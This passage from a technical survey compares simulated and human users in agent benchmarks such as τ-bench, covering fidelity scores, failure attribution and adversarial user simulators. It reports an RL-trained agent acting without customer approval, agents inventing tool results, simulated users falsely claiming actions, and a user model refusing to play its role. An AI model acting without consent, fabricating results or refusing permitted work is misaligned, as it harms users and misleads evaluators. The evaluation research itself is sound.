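But Jain and Sandhu don't say whether they counted conversations or failed criteria, and the two counts can differ a lot. A user that accepts a forbidden refund and then hangs up before making its second request might fail two criteria in one conversation, but the agent can lose only one task reward. If each deviating conversation contained two failed criteria on average, there would be only 67 such conversations, and the loss would be about 1.3 points. For the same reason, adding up the cases in all four groups wouldn't give the number of unfaithful conversations, which is about 696 based on the published scores.

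The 0.515 is uncertain too, because the comparison doesn't hold the task fixed. A hard task can make both the user and the agent go wrong. The agent's mistake may also sometimes come first, for instance if it wrongly refuses a request and the user gives up. Either would make goal deviation look more damaging than it is. With 134 cases spread over 28 combinations of user and domain, many combinations must have had too few cases to include, so the average describes the users and domains where deviation was most common.

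A loss of one to three points is much smaller than the 8 to 10 points that the τ²-bench audit implied for airline and retail. It is also too small to explain the 15-point spread between users, unless one or two users caused most of the deviations.

Premature disclosure affects the conversation more than the score. In one telecom conversation, Qwen3.6-35B opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," so the agent didn't have to ask who was calling. Successful conversations with premature disclosure had, on average, 1.06 fewer tool calls by the agent and 0.26 fewer questions than successful conversations without it, and the difference was in the same direction for all seven users. Jain and Sandhu don't say whether they matched the conversations by task or domain. If they didn't, part of the difference could come from easier tasks, or from the large number of violations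 in telecom, where the user operates the phone.

This matters little if the benchmark is only used to test whether the agent can fix the phone. But it makes the benchmark a misleading test of whether the agent asks the right questions, and an agent trained with such users would earn full reward with less practice at asking them. Jain and Sandhu raise this concern about training but didn't train any agents to test it.

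How quickly a simulated user reveals its requirements may have a larger effect in longer work. In the coding sessions of *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), GPT-5.5 as the user revealed its requirements over more turns than Claude Opus 4.7 did, and its sessions were often 1.5 to 2 times as long. The agents also produced better final work with GPT-5.5, but slower disclosure may not have been the reason, because GPT-5.5 also inspected their files far more often and gave more detailed criticism.

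### Why the reward can't be used to choose a user

In the telecom domain, GPT-5.5 scored a reward of 0.947 with both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated user, so the reward would not help a developer choose between them. But Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47.4% of conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1 mini, and it cost about 29 times as much to run across the four domains. In the other three domains, Sonnet was the more faithful of the two.

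In telecom, fidelity and reward were only weakly linked. In 39.7% of conversations, the user broke at least one criterion and the agent still succeeded. Given the published fidelity scores, this implies that the agent's success rate was about 89% with unfaithful users and 93% with faithful ones.

Across all four domains, 24.4% of successful conversations contained a violation, a smaller share than Zheng and colleagues found with their own checks. About two-thirds of these conversations came from telecom. In the other three domains combined, about 13% of successful conversations contained a violation.

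This seems to contradict the τ²-bench audit, in which telecom users made the fewest errors. The two studies used different user models, but they probably also judged errors by different standards. All eight telecom errors in the audit were premature claims of a transfer, which suggests that the annotators didn't object when a customer volunteered a name. Barres and colleagues print an example conversation in which the agent asks Smith for one form of identification and he gives both his number and his name, which a strict grader could call premature disclosure.

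The reward is no better as a guide to choosing a simulated user for the whole benchmark. Across the seven users, the correlation between mean reward and mean fidelity is about 0.5, but it drops to zero without GPT-5.4 mini, which scored low on both. In retail, Qwen3.6-35B broke a criterion in about 35% of conversations and Gemma 31B in 11%, yet the agent scored ten points higher with Qwen.

Gemma's retail result also suggests that broken criteria explain only part of the user's influence. The agent failed 27 retail tasks with Gemma as the user, but Gemma broke a criterion in only 13 conversations, so at least 14 of the failures happened when Gemma broke none. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was only slightly more faithful, the agent failed 13 tasks. Chance, errors that the criteria didn't cover, and differences in how clearly the two models wrote may each explain some of the gap.

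Jain and Sandhu recommend setting a minimum UFS and then taking the cheapest model that reaches it. That would be Gemma 31B for a minimum of 0.84, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at about three times the price, for 0.86. For 64 attempts at each of 1,000 training tasks, the simulated user would cost about $1,100 with Gemma and $3,600 with Gemini. The rule is sensible, but the two models differ by only 0.019 and attempted each task once. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so these results don't justify paying for Gemini.

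A single score also mixes failures that matter for different purposes. When Jain and Sandhu removed the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B moved from sixth place to third, and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. Disclosure scores were almost unrelated to scores on the other criteria (rank correlation 0.071). The scores without disclosure are therefore more useful to anyone mainly worried about goal drift.

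A model's skill as an agent is also a poor predictor of how well it simulates a user. Qwen3.5-397B was among the best agents that Yano and colleagues tested in Japanese, but as a user it made critical errors in 34% to 50% of conversations, as rated by their model judge. That was about twice GLM-5.2's rate.

### What the criteria miss

Jain and Sandhu list self-contradiction as a possible failure, but none of the 2,141 criteria covers it, so the study doesn't measure how often users contradict what they said earlier. This may be because Opus 4.8 had to tie each criterion to a particular instruction, and it is hard to predict from a hidden goal which of its own statements a user will later contradict.

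The criteria do cover some conflicts between what the user says and the facts. In one telecom conversation, Gemma 26B told the agent, "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now," but it never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. The agent still earned the full task reward. A false report like this can easily lead an agent to look for a different fault, but the agent can recover by having the user check the phone again.

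Telecom also allows a check that needs no judge. Each task lists the changes the user has to make on the phone, such as turning off airplane mode or reseating the SIM card, and a program can look for them in the record. Of the 658 conversations Jain and Sandhu could check this way, 54 lacked a required change. Opus 4.8 had passed the user on every criterion in 23 of the 54, and in 20 it had passed a criterion that directly covered the missing action.

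Not all of these are grading errors. The user may call a tool only on request, so if the agent never mentioned the SIM card, the user was right to leave it alone. Counting every missed change against the user would lower the telecom scores by 0.009 to 0.070 and leave the ranking of the seven users unchanged.

Other ways of scoring simulated users miss more faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as a different goal, missing constraints or an instruction to approve broken work. Scoring methods from three earlier studies detected only five or six of the ten. Users that approved broken work even got higher overall scores than normal users. Zhou and colleagues' own measures detected all ten, though they had designed both the measures and the faults.

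They didn't test UFS, but a researcher could easily do so by deleting one condition from the hidden goal that the user receives, keeping the criteria based on the full goal, and seeing how often the score falls.

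## Simulated and human users compared: who causes the failures

Under measures such as the User Fidelity Score, the ideal user never departs from its instructions, but people who play the same customers do. In one τ-bench retail task, the customer wants to swap a pair of earbuds for the cheapest suitable pair among the other items in the same order, which costs $232.49. A human participant overlooked that restriction and asked for the cheapest option. The agent proposed a $226.49 pair from the wider catalogue, the participant accepted, and the task reward was 0. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer, it kept to the restriction and the agent earned the reward.

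*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes this case of goal drift by a person. The participant worked from a page of instructions, as did participants in the other human studies on τ-bench. These studies measure how well people keep to a written goal, but not how often real customers change their minds.

### How often people cause the failure

Seshadri and colleagues recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person played the customer in four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the retail set five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs.

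They also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty, and decided who was at fault.

| At fault | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 (49%) | 11 (24%) |
| User | 18 (40%) | 28 (62%) |
| Both | 1 (2%) | 5 (11%) |
| Other | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

The agent failed in about 55% of its conversations with American participants. If the user alone caused 62% of those failures, then users alone caused about a third of all conversations to fail. With the simulated user, the agent failed half the time, and the same calculation gives 20%. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the human errors to ambiguity, misunderstanding and instructions that people followed only in part. They warn that a developer who tests only with simulated users will see mostly the agent's own mistakes and miss the problems that real customers cause.

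People get much less of the blame for failures in a second set of human conversations. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, and collected three conversations per task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Kantharuban and Mueller took 483 of these conversations and ran the same tasks with several kinds of simulated user.

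GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, then labelled the main cause of each failed conversation. A researcher corrected and merged its labels over three batches of 100 failures, which included conversations with both people and simulated users. The third batch needed only one correction, so the model labelled the remaining failures with the same categories. The final list has 16 causes. Twelve are the agent's, such as choosing the wrong item or making a change that blocks the customer's next request. Three are the user's: stopping too early, abandoning the assigned role or task, and any other user error. The last covers problems with the environment, such as the conversation reaching its turn limit.

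By this count, people caused 21% of the failures in their conversations, compared with 62% in Seshadri and colleagues' sample. The difference between the agents can't easily explain this, because a stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, so the user's share of the failures should be larger.

The selection of conversations probably explains part of the difference. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5 grade how well each participant had followed the instructions and kept only the conversations that passed. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations and judged that 11 failed, so the filter could have removed a substantial share of human drift. Seshadri and colleagues describe no such filter.

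The 21% may be too low even for the filtered conversations, because some failures labeled as the agent's may be the user's. In one conversation from the earbud task, the agent listed the wrong pair as the cheapest and the user chose it by its item number. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled this as the agent's error, a wrong item. That is fair if the user had mentioned the restriction earlier, but otherwise the user had drifted.

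### Success without the user's failures

Kantharuban and Mueller also recalculated the agent's success rate without the failures that the user or the environment caused:

adjusted success = successes / (successes + failures caused by the agent).

With human users, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 61 out of 100 conversations. The agent caused about 20 of the failures, the user about eight, and the environment about 11. Leaving out the failures caused by the user or the environment raised the agent's success rate from 0.61 to 0.75.

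The comparison included a plain simulated user, which has only the benchmark's prompt, and several others. RealUserSim adds a profile that a language model writes from a real conversation, and PPol adds a persona from a program that its developers evolved to produce realistic behaviour. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings), turns a human conversation into a list of numbers and then into instructions on how to write, such as "use lowercase" or "keep replies very brief". UserLM and USP are separate models trained to write like users.

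| User | Success | Adjusted success | User's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.75 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, plain | 0.70 | 0.81 | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, CUE | 0.70 | 0.81 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, RealUserSim | 0.50 | 0.74 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol | 0.39 | 0.66 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, plain | 0.40 | 0.84 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, CUE | 0.73 | 0.85 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, RealUserSim | 0.29 | 0.74 | 83% |
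| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, PPol | 0.27 | 0.72 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 0.40 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CUE | 0.26 | 0.43 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RealUserSim | 0.18 | 0.36 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PPol | 0.16 | 0.30 | 44% |
| UserLM | 0.22 | 0.70 | 75% |
| USP | 0.07 | 0.53 | 94% |

With RealUserSim on GPT-5.4 Mini, the agent's raw success rate was 11 points lower than with people, but almost all of that difference disappears after the adjustment. The raw score is misleading here because the simulated user spoiled far more conversations than people did, while the agent handled the simulated user about as well as it handled people.

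The plain Gemini user looks faithful because only 9% of failures were attributed to it, but the agent succeeded in just 40% of its conversations. These figures imply that nearly half of the conversations failed because of the environment. Environment failures include conversations that hit the turn limit, so a user that never ends the conversation could cause many of them without being counted as the cause.

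Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that the adjustment removes different conversations for each user. If one user tends to go wrong on hard tasks, the conversations that remain are easier, and the agent's adjusted score comes out too high. A fairer comparison would keep only the tasks on which neither the person nor the simulated user caused a failure.

The failures can also differ even when the totals match. Kantharuban and Mueller paired each human conversation with a simulated one on the same task. Where the agent was at fault in both, they checked whether it had failed in the same way. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, no simulated user scored above 0.24.

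### Scores that come out too high or too low

Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each user model and found that the agent's average score varied by nearly nine points. The agent averaged 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers note that Sonnet 4.5's training data may have included the benchmark's tasks.

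On the 18 tasks that people also played, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with the simulated user and 45.2% with American participants. The gap was wider at some difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, where every conversation with the simulated user had failed, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user but with only 39.0% of people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation understates the agent's ability on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderate ones.

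The finding on the hardest tasks is partly due to how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks at 0% would probably have scored higher in a second set of simulated runs too. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the finding on the moderate tasks, though that finding is based on only three tasks. The agent averaged about 68% across all retail tasks, so a second set of runs would, if anything, tend to score above 60%.

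In another experiment, they told the simulated user to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but with five runs per task, chance alone would move about seven tasks.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found a larger average gap. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the user than with people. With the four models trained specifically to simulate people or users, it succeeded less often than with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

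*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a user simulator of the same name, reports an even wider gap. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user. With two small general-purpose models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, its success rate was only about 48% and 49%. With models trained to simulate users, the rate was always within 10.3 points of the human figure.

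The size of that gap is doubtful. The human figure of 63.6% is identical to the one Zhou, Sun and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2, and Phan and colleagues also give the same human reference values for behaviour. Phan and colleagues describe no new human conversations, so they probably compared a newer agent's results with simulated users to an older agent's results with people. If so, some of the 19 to 21 points reflect progress from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

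No single human success rate can serve as the target. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of White Americans who spoke mostly Standard American English and 39.4% of Black Americans who spoke mostly African American Vernacular English. The simulated user's 50% was close to the first group's rate but about 11 points too high for the second. Differences in age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty did not account for the gap between the two groups. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was wider, at 52.1% and 33.4%. Among people aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were small enough to be chance.

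### Too cooperative and too forthcoming

To measure how closely a simulated user resembles people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues built the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100. It averages six scores:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

D1 to D4 cover communication style, the way information comes out, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several measurable habits, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a habit has the value M for the simulated user and H for people, its score is

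100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, across groups of easier and harder tasks, between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. Eval measures how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's.

Of the 31 simulated users, DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, scoring 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulated users were generally too cooperative and gave too much information at once. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When an agent made a mistake, people tended to become blunt or accusing, while simulated users politely tried something else.

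In one retail task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and postcode, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The human conversation took eight turns and the simulated one took three.

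Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that such users create an "easy mode" that inflates the agent's score. This is plausible, but their own figures suggest that how users communicate matters less than the index implies. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 on communication style, yet its calibration error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 measured between groups of people. Jain and Sandhu likewise found that premature disclosure barely changed GPT-5.5's success rate. Human mistakes, which the filter only partly removes, could also explain part of the gap.

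The researchers also tried to fix the problem by prompting GPT-5 Mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and the USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

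### Keeping to the goal or resembling people

The case for goal fidelity is that τ-bench's scoring assumes the user keeps to the written goal. If a simulated user made mistakes as often as Seshadri and colleagues' participants apparently did, a perfect agent would succeed only about two-thirds of the time, and its pass^4 would be about 0.19 if the errors were independent. It would then take many more runs to tell two good agents apart.

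Supporters of human likeness care instead about how the agent will do with customers. An agent that succeeds with a patient and well-organised user may still fail when people are vague, abrupt or mistaken. The automatic score is also a poor guide to user satisfaction. Participants in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. This disagreement is too large to ignore, although the participants were playing a role and weren't customers with money at stake.

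Phan and colleagues have evidence that people change their goals when the need is their own. They had GPT-5.6 search 2,155 real conversations with AI assistants in which the users had also recorded their thoughts. It found 285 cases of a user judging the answer by a standard they hadn't stated, and 94 of a user adding or tightening requirements after the assistant had made progress. The resulting list of 13 behaviours also includes self-contradiction.

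They then trained MIMESIS to show these behaviours in customer-support conversations. The reward was

R = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5,

where e scores whether the behaviour appears, p its timing, n how natural it sounds and c whether the user stays consistent with the scenario's facts and policies. Each score has a maximum of 1, so a user that ignored the scenario completely could still earn 0.9. In practice, consistency hardly changed during training, but the reward gives it little protection.

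The training produced a simulated user whose effect on the agent was close to that of people. The 9-billion-parameter version had a calibration error of 0.069 on τ-bench, the lowest of the simulated users compared. The simulated user also seems useful for training agents. Phan and colleagues trained a small agent, Qwen3-8B, with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested it with nine other simulated users in eight environments. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. They didn't test the trained agents with people, so the result only shows that the skills carry over to other simulated users.

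A user model can also fail by refusing to play its part, before its fidelity or likeness can be assessed. Claude Opus 5 was one of the nine test users, and Phan and colleagues report that its refusals affected the results in PersuadeGym, a persuasion environment. If a user model refuses entirely, no agent can win any conversation, so every agent scores zero.

Attempts to make simulated users more human have often, but not always, made them less faithful. Of the GPT-5.4 Mini users in Kantharuban and Mueller's comparison, PPol was the hardest for a judge model to tell from a person, and it caused 53% of the agent's failures, compared with 29% for the plain user. But CUE on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was much harder to tell from a person than the plain Gemini user, and it caused 16% of failures, a smaller share than people did.

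Simulated users' goals need to be checked even when the users resemble real ones on average. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, whose planted faults exposed gaps in earlier scoring methods, also compared six simulated users on 351 real work sessions, such as building a website with an agent. They found that comparing whole populations can miss a user that pursues the wrong goal or ignores a constraint. For example, a hundred simulated customers may use the right mix of short and long messages while several ask for the wrong product. The researchers therefore score three things: how well each conversation matches the original user's goal, constraints and persona; the overall patterns across conversations; and the resulting ranking of agents. None of the six simulated users came first on all three.

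A simulated user's fidelity to its goal matters more than its likeness to a human when agents are ranked against a fixed answer or trained on a reward that checks for that answer. Human likeness matters more for predicting how an agent will do in use and for finding the customers it serves badly. Much of what makes people difficult, such as short messages, impatience and poor memory for order numbers, doesn't require a change of goal, so a benchmark can include it and keep its scoring valid. A benchmark can also include a change of mind if the hidden goal specifies it. An unplanned change of mind needs a different kind of scoring, because the correct ending then depends on what the user said in the conversation.

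Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Their participants all talked to GPT-5.2, and those in Seshadri and colleagues' study all talked to GPT-4o, so neither study shows whether people would rank agents in the same order as simulated users do.

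## Difficult users written by hand to keep their goal

A customer can be rude, chatty or hard to follow and still want the same flight. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built difficult customers of this kind for MultiWOZ and τ-bench. They took four behaviours from marketing research and from logs of real conversations with chatbots:

- Unavailable services: the customer adds three requests that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a special meal on a flight.
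- Digressions: while trying to exchange a bookshelf, the customer remarks that skiing burns 600 calories an hour, and complains if the agent ignores this.
- Impatience: the customer may get angry when the agent reports a failure, or has all the information and still hasn't finished. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
- Incomplete messages: the customer writes "Book train, 2", or sends a message that breaks off halfway.

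### How the information still reaches the agent

GPT-4.1-mini plays the user with τ-bench's usual prompt, and several other model calls keep it on its goal. The first splits the goal into pieces. For Aarav Garcia, who wants to change a flight from Atlanta to Philadelphia, the pieces are his user ID, the route, the new date, the cheapest economy fare and a refund to the original payment method. After each message, a tracker ticks off the pieces that Garcia has mentioned. If he tries to end the conversation before mentioning them all, another call adds the missing pieces to his message. A further check deletes the stop marker if the agent still has something to do, which prevents the kind of early ending found in the τ²-bench audit.

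Two of the behaviours need their own safeguards. When a message breaks off, the tracker marks the lost piece as unsent, so the user has to give it again. The model that invents the impossible requests may not replace or contradict anything in the original goal, and the user makes these requests only on the condition that the agent can fulfil them. For example, one invented customer wants to compare the sound of several earbuds before deciding on an exchange. Without the condition, the customer might refuse the exchange, and the agent would lose the task reward.

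### How well the users kept to their goals

After each conversation, GPT-4o-mini checked whether the user had conveyed every piece of the goal. Shim and colleagues reran any conversation that failed until it passed. Of 1,230 conversations, 37 (3.0%) failed the first time. In 18 of these the checker was wrong, for example because it didn't match "Wi-Fi" with "internet". In ten, the user never mentioned a fallback that it turned out not to need. In the other nine, it left out background details, such as an interest in gaming. The agent doesn't seem to have missed anything essential in any of the 37.

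This is a very good result, but the check detects only missing information, not false statements or forbidden concessions. In one conversation that Shim and colleagues print, a customer called James Kovacs wants to return the bookshelf. The agent says the system lists the order as "processed", not "delivered", but Kovacs insists that it has arrived. If the agent read the database correctly, the simulated user made up the delivery. A user could also state its whole goal and then accept an option that the goal rules out.

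Rerunning conversations until the user mentions its fallback also favours conversations in which the user reveals the fallback too early or the agent fails to find the first choice. With only ten such cases, this can't have changed the results much.

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* searches for difficult users automatically, but it also reran these hand-written users with newer agents and a stricter check. As few as 46% of retail conversations passed on the first try.

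### How much harder the agent's task became

Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 89 MultiWOZ scenarios and 157 τ-bench tasks, with four attempts at each. The table shows how much the agent's success rate fell, as a share of its rate with a cooperative user. GPT-4.1-mini was the strongest of the five.

| Behaviour | MultiWOZ, average of five agents | MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini | τ-bench, average of five agents | τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini |
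|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable services | 13% | 4% | 11% | 8% |
| Digressions | 31% | 4% | 28% | 13% |
| Impatience | 8% | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| Incomplete messages | 24% | 5% | 11% | 0% |

Digressions hurt agents' performance the most, mainly because agents more often failed to make the booking or change at all. The limit of 30 steps per conversation explains part of this, because the user complains whenever the agent ignores a remark, and each complaint uses up more steps. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-nano ran out of steps in 44% of conversations with a digressing user and 15% with a cooperative one. When Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50 steps, the drop in Qwen3-30B's performance shrank from 21 percentage points to 13.

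The other behaviours led to different mistakes. On MultiWOZ, Qwen3-235B invented tool results more than three times as often when users made impossible requests. Incomplete messages led several agents to call MultiWOZ's tools with made-up parameters. They rarely did this on τ-bench, where the prompt already contains the full tool documentation, and this may be why incomplete messages did less harm there.

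The figures for impatience are probably too low for a real help desk. Shim and colleagues removed the agents' option to transfer customers to a human because agents overused it. In 240 trial conversations on τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 cooperative customers and 87 impatient ones. Most of those transfers would have counted as failures.

These agents are now old, but stronger ones also have trouble with difficult customers. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2026), which simulates human traits such as impatience, reports average losses of 4% to 20% across frontier models on its own version of τ-bench.

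### Why a prompt isn't enough

A simpler way to make a simulated user difficult is to describe the difficult behaviour in its prompt. Shim and colleagues compared this method with their full simulator, giving each difficult user two behaviours and using GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. The figures for difficult users are averages over the six possible pairs of behaviours.

| Simulator | Agent success, cooperative user | Agent success, difficult user | Difficult users that conveyed the whole goal at the first attempt |
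|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, prompt only | 95.5% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
| MultiWOZ, full simulator | 92.7% | 80.9% | 94.6% |
| τ-bench, prompt only | 38.9% | 42.0% | 93.8% |
| τ-bench, full simulator | 45.5% | 37.4% | 97.2% |

On τ-bench, the prompted users didn't lower the agent's success. The full simulator made the task harder on both benchmarks, and its users conveyed their goals at least as reliably as the prompted users did.

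On τ-bench, the agent's success rate with cooperative users was nearly seven points higher under the full simulator, although both rates exclude conversations with missing information. The check on early endings may explain much of the difference. Judging by the τ²-bench audit, removing critical errors would also produce a gain of about this size. But there was no such gain on MultiWOZ, so chance may have played a part.

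### Changes of goal that belong to the task

These customers are all meant to keep the same goal throughout. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead makes goal changes part of the task. Its benchmark has 490 scenarios in which a simulated user asks a chat assistant that has no tools about topics such as travel, money or work. Two of its five types of challenge involve changing goals.

In a Preference Override, a firm requirement forces an exception to one of the user's preferences. For example, one user has built every report in spreadsheets for eight years and needs help with four pieces of work, one of which turns out to require a live dashboard that managers can filter by clicking. The assistant passes if it recommends a dashboard tool for that piece and keeps to spreadsheets for the simple ones.

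In a Goal Shift, the user moves from an open question to carrying out the plan as if the question were settled. For example, a new graduate asks whether a freelance business could reach eight clients and $2,800 a month within three months. The assistant points out problems with the numbers and the workload. Later, the graduate is about to visit the first shop and asks what else to think about. To pass, the assistant must return to the unsolved problems instead of only helping with the sales pitch.

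The scorer can account for the change because the scenario file records it before the conversation starts. The file lists the facts, the stage at which the user reveals each one, the final request, and what the assistant's last reply must and must not contain. The simulated user and the scorer both use this file. A language model extracts the relevant evidence from the last reply, and fixed rules then determine whether the assistant passes. When the drift is unscripted, as when Mei Davis chooses the exchange in τ-bench, the scorer has no record of the change and still checks for the original ending.

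A scripted change is useful only if the user follows the script. In TurnFlow, a model reads the assistant's reply, fixed rules choose the user's next action, and another model call puts it into words. Chen, Li and colleagues checked 40 scenarios by hand and found that this user presented the test correctly in 35. A user whose actions were fixed in advance did so in 14, and a user given the whole scenario in its prompt did so in three. In one scenario, the user has to find a children's camp that costs at most 500 yuan and doesn't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. The prompted user moved the lesson and relaxed the budget limit, which removed the conflict the assistant was supposed to notice.

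The nine models tested passed 57% of the Preference Overrides on average but only 25% of the Goal Shifts. They passed 92% of the scenarios that mainly required keeping track of changing facts. The low Goal Shift result depends partly on a debatable view of what counts as good help, since some people would want an assistant to warn them once and then do as they ask. Human reviewers fully accepted 87 of 100 scenarios from across the benchmark.

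Chen, Li and colleagues also took cases that models consistently failed and put all the user's information into a single prompt. This fixed 55% of the Preference Override failures but only one of 64 Goal Shift failures. The Goal Shift result doesn't show that those cases are hard in every format, because the single prompt leaves out the assistant's earlier warnings, which it often should return to. Of 22 Goal Shift cases that models had consistently passed as conversations, only three still passed consistently as single prompts.

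### Information that goes missing on the way

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, kept the user cooperative and masked parts of its messages instead. They split every message after the first into sentences, and each sentence had a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with the marker "inaudible". The simulated user still sees its own messages in full, so it has no record of what the agent missed. In their example, a customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and asks for a refund to a credit card. The agent receives everything except the order number.

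The table shows the success rates of a small agent, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after reinforcement learning with an unmasked user. ToolWOZ is a set of booking tasks.

| Tasks and agent | Nothing masked | 20% masked | 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail, untrained | 46.7% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| τ²-bench retail, trained | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| ToolWOZ, untrained | 77.3% | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| ToolWOZ, trained | 85.5% | 80.5% | 74.6% |

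The retail figures come from only 34 tasks, so they are less certain than the ToolWOZ ones. Standard training with masked users brought no clear improvement with the difficult users.

Bao and colleagues tested how much it helps to ask the user to repeat a message. They took 150 ToolWOZ conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something important, and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the score by 11.0 points. Having the agent ask the user once to repeat the message raised it by 4.5 points, 41% as much. An audit then found errors in the labels of 45 conversations. In the other 105, asking once recovered only 25% of the benefit of restoring the text.

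Even if the repeated message was also masked at the 40% rate, about 60% would still be recoverable. Asking after every masked message recovered just 12%, so the agent itself must be part of the problem. Telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered 14%. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't recognise which part of the task is still open.

Worryingly, training also made the agent more likely to act without the customer's approval in the retail tasks. When masking removed the customer's "yes", the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time, while the trained one went ahead without it 78% of the time. The reward depends only on the final database, so it did not discourage this.

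### Separating difficulty from drift

A task with a difficult user is still fair if the agent could have earned the reward by following the policy and using only what it knew or could find out, without lucky guesses. Otherwise, the conversation was unwinnable and the result shouldn't count against the agent. This test doesn't detect benign errors or premature disclosure.

Suppose Aarav Garcia, from Shim and colleagues' study, also asks for a special meal. The agent can explain that it can't arrange one, change his flight as he wishes and earn the reward. But if he refused to change flights without the meal, the agent could never get the "yes" that the policy requires, so it couldn't earn the reward.

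One TurnFlow user wants a communication plan for the week. A software changeover needs a live call at 4:30 p.m., but the user leaves the office at 4:15 that day. The benchmark's own simulator includes both times in its messages, so an attentive assistant can spot the conflict and pass. The user with fixed actions left out the departure time. Its later messages were also fixed, so asking about its schedule probably wouldn't have helped, and the assistant had no fair way to pass.

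The customer with the water bottle passes the test. The agent can ask for the order number again or, if the shop's rules allow it, look it up in the customer's account. Even with 40% of sentences masked, three requests in a row would all fail only about 6% of the time.

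## StressSim: a user optimised to make the agent fail

Shim and colleagues chose their four difficult behaviours in advance and used the same ones on every agent. A developer who wants to find the worst that a genuine customer could do to one particular agent might prefer to try many kinds of user and keep those that make the agent fail. StressSim, from October 2026, automates this search. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, of Imperial College London and the company Safe Intelligence, describe it in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*. They require the user to keep pursuing its hidden goal.

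### Why a reward for failure pays for drift

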